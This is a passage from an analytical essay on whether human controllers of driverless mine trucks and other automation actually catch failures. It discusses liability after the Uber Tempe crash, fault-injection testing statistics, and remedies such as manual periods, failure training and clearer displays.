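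Chinese policy treats removing people from dangerous places as a safety measure in itself. A campaign that began in 2015 promoted replacing workers with machines and reducing their number through automation. Official guidance from 2024 set a target for intelligent equipment or robots to do at least 30 percent of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. The Work Safety Law requires employers who adopt new technology to understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train their workers, but not to prove that supervision works. The national robot standard, GB 11291, follows earlier editions of ISO 10218. Treating fewer workers as progress probably does make mines safer, because it takes drivers out of the pit, but it gives mine operators little reason to add a second controller.

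The table compares the six more specific texts.

| Text | Person present | Capability | Proof that supervision works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Not checked by the machine | View, alerts and limited orders, for mobile machines only | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone assigned to oversee | Understand, override and stop | Documented measures, but no measured performance |
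| Western Australian code | Supervisors of staff | Safe shutdown and trained workers | Competence assessments and recommended drills |
| New South Wales guidance | Supervision where safety law makes it necessary | Collision avoidance and isolation | Recommended review of critical controls |
| ISO 17757 | Not continuously | Monitoring, access control and remote stop | Risk assessment of the system |
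| ISO 10218 | In manual mode | Guards, sensors and stops | Tests of equipment only |

### Who takes the blame

The best-known prosecution of someone who supervised an autonomous machine comes from road testing, not industry. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was later prosecuted, was in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

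The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not predicted that she would cross the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent needless braking, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

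The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

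The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. She argues that in both cases attention settled on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the system had contributed to them.

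The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided it. Looking at a phone is also more of a choice than the gradual loss of attention that psychologists observe, so a court can reasonably punish it. But Uber chose to rely on one person's unbroken attention after removing the second crew member and disabling the Volvo's automatic braking, either of which could have compensated for a lapse. Elish's idea helps explain why only one party faced charges, but it does not settle how much blame Vasquez deserved.

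The idea fits better when the supervisor could not have changed the outcome. Suppose a truck slides on a wet ramp for nine seconds and injures someone. The controller's job description includes responsibility for safe operation, and the log shows that the controller never pressed stop. This looks like negligence to anyone who has not worked out how much time the controller had to act. A company that names a controller as a safeguard without checking whether the controller can act as one also makes that person easy to blame, perhaps unintentionally.

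Australian law offers some protection against this. A business cannot transfer its safety duty to another person, so appointing a controller does not relieve a mine of its own. The controller still has a personal duty to take reasonable care and could be prosecuted for neglecting it. Whether the controller neglected it should depend on the same five conditions that a safety case needs. A controller who had neither the information nor the time to stop a truck did not neglect that duty by letting it continue.

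## How to test whether supervision works, and how to restore it

Mine managers who want to know whether their controllers would have caught a mistake will probably look first at how often the controllers overrule the system. Suppose one controller's log records two rejections among 1,000 proposed routes. At least three situations would produce that log.

| Situation | Wrong routes | Wrong routes caught | Good routes blocked | Rejections |
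|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, attentive person | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Worse machine, inattentive person | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Perfect machine, mistaken person | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the earlier notation for an approval step, the rejection rate is p·d + (1 − p)·f, where p is the machine's error rate, d is the share of errors the person catches, and f is the share of good proposals the person blocks. All three cannot be determined from the rejection rate alone, so a low or high rate does not prove whether supervision works. To measure d, the mine has to know which routes were wrong, and the most practical way is to insert some wrong routes itself.

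### What to measure

In *fault injection*, testers create a fault on purpose and record what the operator does. This is safest in a simulator. Testers could recreate the skid on the overwatered ramp that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe. The scenario would start half an hour before the skid, with a radio report of standing water that arrives while the controller is handling an access request. The controller passes the test if they slow the trucks or close the ramp before the first truck reaches the water.

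A simulator cannot reproduce a dull night shift, so some tests have to take place in the live control room. Testers should use only faults that do no harm whether the controller misses them or reacts. For example, they could give an empty truck on an empty road the wrong destination, and correct it themselves after five minutes. They should not fake a skid on the live map, because the controller might brake real trucks on a wet ramp. Testers should also count how often the controller overrules correct routes, since someone who rejects everything would catch every fault.

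Detecting a fault should count as a success only if the operator responds in time. Testers should time each response from the first available sign of trouble until the machine is safe, not just until the operator acknowledges an alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar deadline in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. When the aid failed to raise an alarm, students had to report the fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range, or it counted as missed. A mine should likewise report the share of responses that meet the deadline instead of the average response time. Three responses of one minute and one of 17 minutes average five minutes, which looks fine against a ten-minute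 deadline even though one response in four came too late.

Test faults are few, but a control room can log operators' checks all day and compare them with the checks that were needed. For each diagnosis, Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify it and measured what share of them each student opened before ordering the repair. The average was 60 percent. The last diagnosis was wrong, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

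The score therefore partly predicted who would fail. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Earlier checking also did not differ measurably between students who caught the aid's first silent failure and those who missed it. A low score is a reason to investigate, but an operator with a perfect score could still miss a fault.

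Testers also need to cover the end of the shift. If controllers catch 90 percent of faults in the first two hours but only 70 percent in the last two, a mine needs about 60 test faults in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. No single controller should receive that many, so the mine would have to pool results from the whole team.

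### How many test faults are enough

If an operator catches a share d of faults and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all n test faults is dⁿ. An operator who catches 90 percent of faults has a 5.2 percent chance of catching all 28 in a test of 28, and a 4.7 percent chance of catching all 29 in a test of 29. So catching 29 out of 29 supports a detection rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. The same method gives the other rows.

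| Claimed detection rate | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Safety cases usually use a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator, which corresponds to the 90 percent row. Some owners would like to claim 0.01, which corresponds to the 99 percent row. A mine can realistically collect the 29 results needed for the 90 percent row, but collecting the 299 needed for the 99 percent row would take years.

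Good operators will often fail this test. Someone who catches 95 percent of faults has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 29, and allowing one miss in 46 raises the chance of passing only to 32 percent. A failed test therefore means that the mine has not demonstrated a 90 percent catch rate, but it does not show that the operator's rate is below 90 percent.

The numbers also apply only to the kind of fault and the people tested. A mine can infer little from 29 reports of wet ramps about whether its controllers would notice misrouted trucks. An average can also hide one person's failure. If nine of ten controllers catch every fault and the tenth catches none, the team averages 90 percent, but the mine has no working supervisor whenever the tenth is on duty.

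Comparing results before and after a remedy raises another problem, because a remedy may simply make people readier to intervene. Researchers try to separate this readiness from the ability to tell faults from normal operation. The usual measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faults caught, F is the share of healthy cases in which the person intervened, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note that recent studies of visual inspection favour a different measure:

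dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)], with s = 0.6

Suppose that after training, a controller catches 70 percent of faults instead of 50 percent, but intervenes in 10 percent of healthy cases instead of 2 percent. The usual measure of discrimination falls from 2.05 to 1.81, while the measure that uses s rises slightly, from 1.49 to 1.57. Sterchi and colleagues examined the measures in simulated baggage inspection, including an experiment with 31 security officers, so a value of s that suits X-ray images may not suit haulage. A mine would do better to report both percentages and work out what the missed faults and needless interventions cost.

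### When the test changes the behaviour

Controllers watch more closely when they expect a test, so an announced test measures what they can do, while an unannounced one better reflects what they normally do. It makes sense to begin with an announced test, since a controller who fails it is unlikely to do better without warning. The mine can tell staff to expect unannounced tests without saying when. But if it punishes individual misses, controllers may warn each other about the tests or stop trucks at the slightest doubt.

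Frequent test faults distort the results in a different way, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In the earlier example, about once every 17 shifts, a controller with 25 trucks faced a fault that only a person could catch. Adding one test fault per shift would make such faults 18 times as frequent, so the controller would probably catch a larger share of them than without the tests. If ten controllers each get one test a month, faults stay fairly rare, but the mine needs three months to collect 29 results and two and a half years to collect 299.

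Airports use this distortion deliberately. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new American baggage scanners would randomly display fictional images of items such as guns and record how screeners responded. Aviation officials hoped that this *threat image projection* would make screeners more diligent. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, airports now typically use it to measure how many threats screeners detect. It also gives screeners regular practice and feedback, which they almost never get from real guns. But the detection rate is measured on screeners who regularly see test images, and it may fall if the airport switches the images off, so a mine that relies on such a rate in its safety case has to keep testing.

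Realistic faults are harder to produce in a mine than in an X-ray image. If every test involves an empty truck with the wrong destination, controllers will learn to recognise the tests and may then dismiss a real fault as another one. They should therefore respond to every fault in the same way, and find out only afterwards whether it was a test. Ten tests a month at two minutes each would take only 20 minutes of a controller's time. Most of the cost would come from designing varied faults and from the production lost when controllers react to them.

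### Returning work to the operator

Briefly returning a task to manual control is one of the better-tested ways to restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while a computer monitored the engine. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had detected too few failures to meet a set standard took over. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

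All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had been given the task back detected significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through a twelve-hour shift. If a mine had to repeat the manual period at the same rate, ten minutes in every 90, each controller would spend 80 minutes of the shift doing the task manually. Returning the task only to the controllers who need it would take less time, but the mine would first have to identify them.

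A haulage controller cannot steer 25 trucks by hand, but could manually assign the trucks for one excavator, or monitor the temperature of the conveyor bearing without an alarm while the automatic cut-out stays on. Either might make the controller more alert to faults in that task, though the mine would have to test this by injecting faults.

The timing of manual periods also matters. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which control alternated between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt work on several tasks. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when control returned to them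 on a fixed schedule than when its return depended on how long they had looked away from the road. A control room should therefore tell controllers in advance when a manual period will begin, and postpone it if a storm arrives.

Ten minutes of manual work may restore attention, but it will not preserve a skill that takes months to learn. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that people who had used the most automated of three aids had problems when they returned to manual control. This suggests that regular practice could preserve some manual skill, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough. One shift in the pit every three months would take each controller out of the control room for four shifts a year. The mine could find a suitable interval by testing how well controllers judge a wet ramp one, three and six months after their last shift in the pit.

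### Training with a machine that fails

Bahner and colleagues also used the life-support simulation to compare two kinds of training. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained for an hour with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that caught every fault.

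In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent also missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. The difference was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time, 22 percent of the warned students missed it too, against 18 percent of the others, so the others seem to have learned almost as much from a single failure as the warned students had from the training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also report in *Misuse of automation* that failures have the stronger effect on how people later behave towards an aid. In a mine, the training is valuable because people learn this lesson before the first real failure, which may injure somebody.

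However, students who had practised with missed alarms were just as likely as the others to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, training with wrong diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not make them look around more while the aid was silent. Controllers therefore need practice with each kind of failure, including missed hazards, wrong routes and maps that no longer match the mine.

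These results qualify the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training sharply reduced one of the two errors that automation bias causes, missing a fault when no alarm sounds, and left the other unchanged. But the students took the test on the same day as the training, so the effect could fade within weeks. An hour of such training every three months would take ten controllers 40 hours a year, plus the cost of the simulator. The mine should also check for needless interventions afterwards, since people who have just seen a machine fail may trust it too little.

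### Shorter watches and clearer displays

The European Union allows baggage screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over that time, and that many airports would find longer periods more practical. The limit is a reasonable precaution, but it is weak evidence that 20 minutes is the right length for another job.

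Applied to a haulage control room, the rule would divide a twelve-hour shift into 36 watches with 35 handovers. At two minutes each, the handovers would take 70 minutes, and in any of them the outgoing controller could leave out a fact the next one needs. If two controllers alternated and did nothing else, a post staffed around the clock would need about ten people instead of five, which would add $500,000 a year at the salary assumed earlier. A relief controller to cover proper breaks, especially late in a night shift, is likely to be better value.

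A display that shows what a machine intends to do could help both busy and bored controllers, because they have less to work out when they look. Cabrall and colleagues describe research by Seppelt and Lee on cars that automatically keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. Seppelt and Lee found that drivers were helped by a display that made the automation's limits visible by continuously showing the gap, the closing speed and the time to a collision. Price and colleagues conveyed the automation's capability by making the car follow the centre of the lane more tightly or more loosely, and drivers adjusted their trust accordingly.

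Driverless truck systems already display one part of each truck's planned movement, the permission line. A controller's screen could also show each truck's planned speed on a ramp and the distance it would need to stop there. If the calculation assumes a dry surface, the displayed stopping distance will be too short on a wet ramp. Clearer displays take design work and screen space. Before buying new screens for every desk, a mine should compare how well controllers detect the same test faults on the old and new ones.

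### Six ways to keep supervisors engaged

Cabrall and colleagues sorted recommendations from influential research on automation into six groups. They focused on cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, but also drew on other fields. The last column applies each approach to haulage.

| Approach | Share of studies recommending it | Example in a haulage control room |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Under about 5% | Keep people out of the zone and let the trucks stop themselves |
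| Reduce the amount of supervision | About 50% | Return one task to the controller at set times |
| Change how the role feels | Under about 20% | Let controllers steer a shared plan instead of watching a finished one |
| Train, select or reward people | About 50% | Practise with automation failures |
| Support people's thinking | About 70% or more | Show what each truck intends to do |
| Use the surroundings of the task | About 70% or more | Show weather and nearby crews beside each alert |

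These shares measure how often researchers recommend an approach, not how well it works. People who study supervision may be unlikely to recommend abolishing it, and changing a display is easier than changing a truck. Only the least recommended of the six approaches can work for a hazard that develops in seconds.

Some ideas in the third group also carry a risk. Cabrall and colleagues cite the designer Donald Norman's proposal that automation could keep people attentive by seeming less capable than it is. A controller who discovered this would have good reason to ignore the next sign of trouble, which might be real.

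Carmakers have mostly relied on instructions and warnings to keep drivers attentive. Cabrall and colleagues found that Tesla's system at the time escalated in five stages after the first warning, ending with hazard lights about 37 seconds later. A haul truck at 40 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. A control room could use similar prompts to detect a sleeping controller, but a controller who presses a button every few minutes may still not be following the trucks.

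### What the 2026 frameworks propose

Two frameworks from 2026 extend these ideas to the oversight of AI. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a better standard than whether a supervisor is present. They distinguish three achievements, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that human and system together outperform either alone. They also add two layers to real-time supervision. In the systemic layer, developers or designers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts.

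The systemic layer addresses a gap in many control rooms, where nobody counts errors across shifts. A mine could assign someone to count them, with the authority to have the software changed. Gaube and colleagues propose a definition, a structure and a template for documenting oversight, and they fill in the template for several fields, but they do not report an experiment in which supervisors who used the framework caught more errors. Serious harm is too rare at most sites to serve as the measure of success, so a mine that adopts their definition still needs to test supervisors with injected faults.

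Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers of AI agents add deliberate pauses at important decisions and displays that help people regain awareness of what the agent is doing. They recommend that employers rotate supervisors, preserve their professional skills and train them to recognise fatigue. They did not test these recommendations, but each is specific enough for an employer to test. For instance, a mine could introduce a pause before the system reopens a ramp and check whether controllers catch more wrong proposals or merely approve them a few seconds later.

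### A procedure for one control room

Suppose a mine has ten controllers and its safety case relies on them for three hazards: a skid, water on a ramp, and a truck that the system routes towards a crew at work. The engineers first write down what the controller has to do about each hazard and how much time is available. For a skid, the controller needs about 14 seconds and has five. Testing and training cannot close that gap, so the mine immediately removes the controllers' safety credit for skids and sets the system to slow the trucks whenever a ramp may be wet.

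Over the next three months, each controller receives three unannounced tests for each of the other two hazards, some of them late in the shift. For one hazard, a grader driver reports water on a ramp that is dry. For the other, the system proposes a route along a road that the map shows as occupied but that is empty and closed. The results below are invented.

| Hazard | Deadline | Caught in time, first round | Repair | Caught in time, second round |
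|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on a ramp | 20 minutes | 21 of 30 | Drivers in the pit can send a speed-limit request straight to the controller's screen | 30 of 30 |
| Truck routed towards a crew | 5 minutes | 14 of 30 | Clearer route preview, and training with wrong routes | 22 of 30 |

After the first round, the engineers check each miss against the five conditions for intervention: information, time, authority, a working means of acting, and competence. Most of the missed water reports came while the controller was on the telephone. The controllers knew what to do but had not received the message, so the mine changes how the message reaches them instead of retraining them. In the wrong-route cases, controllers had looked at the map but had not compared it with the crew list, so they need both a better display and practice.

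In the second round, 30 catches out of 30 support a detection rate of at least 90 percent for reported water, so the mine can keep the customary credit for that hazard. The credit doesn't cover unreported water. The engineers should decide in advance how many rounds they will allow. A team that catches just under 90 percent of faults has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 29-fault test by luck. If the mine repeats the test up to ten times and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to 38 percent.

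Controllers caught 22 of the 30 wrong routes, which supports a detection rate of only about 57 percent. The mine therefore removes the credit for supervision from its risk calculation for this hazard too. It can redesign the system so that a crew's own transmitters close the road to driverless trucks, with a second, independent check in case a transmitter fails. Or it can keep the trucks off any road next to a crew and accept longer routes while the work lasts. If it can do neither, it should stop driverless haulage there whenever a crew is present. Controllers can still stop a truck they see heading the wrong way.

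Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call for continued training and competency assessment as mines modify their systems, and mines should repeat these tests then too. A software update or a new display can change what controllers notice. If the mine raises the number of trucks per controller from 25 to 30, the earlier 30 catches no longer support the credit for wet ramps, and the controllers have to pass the tests again with the larger fleet to regain it.
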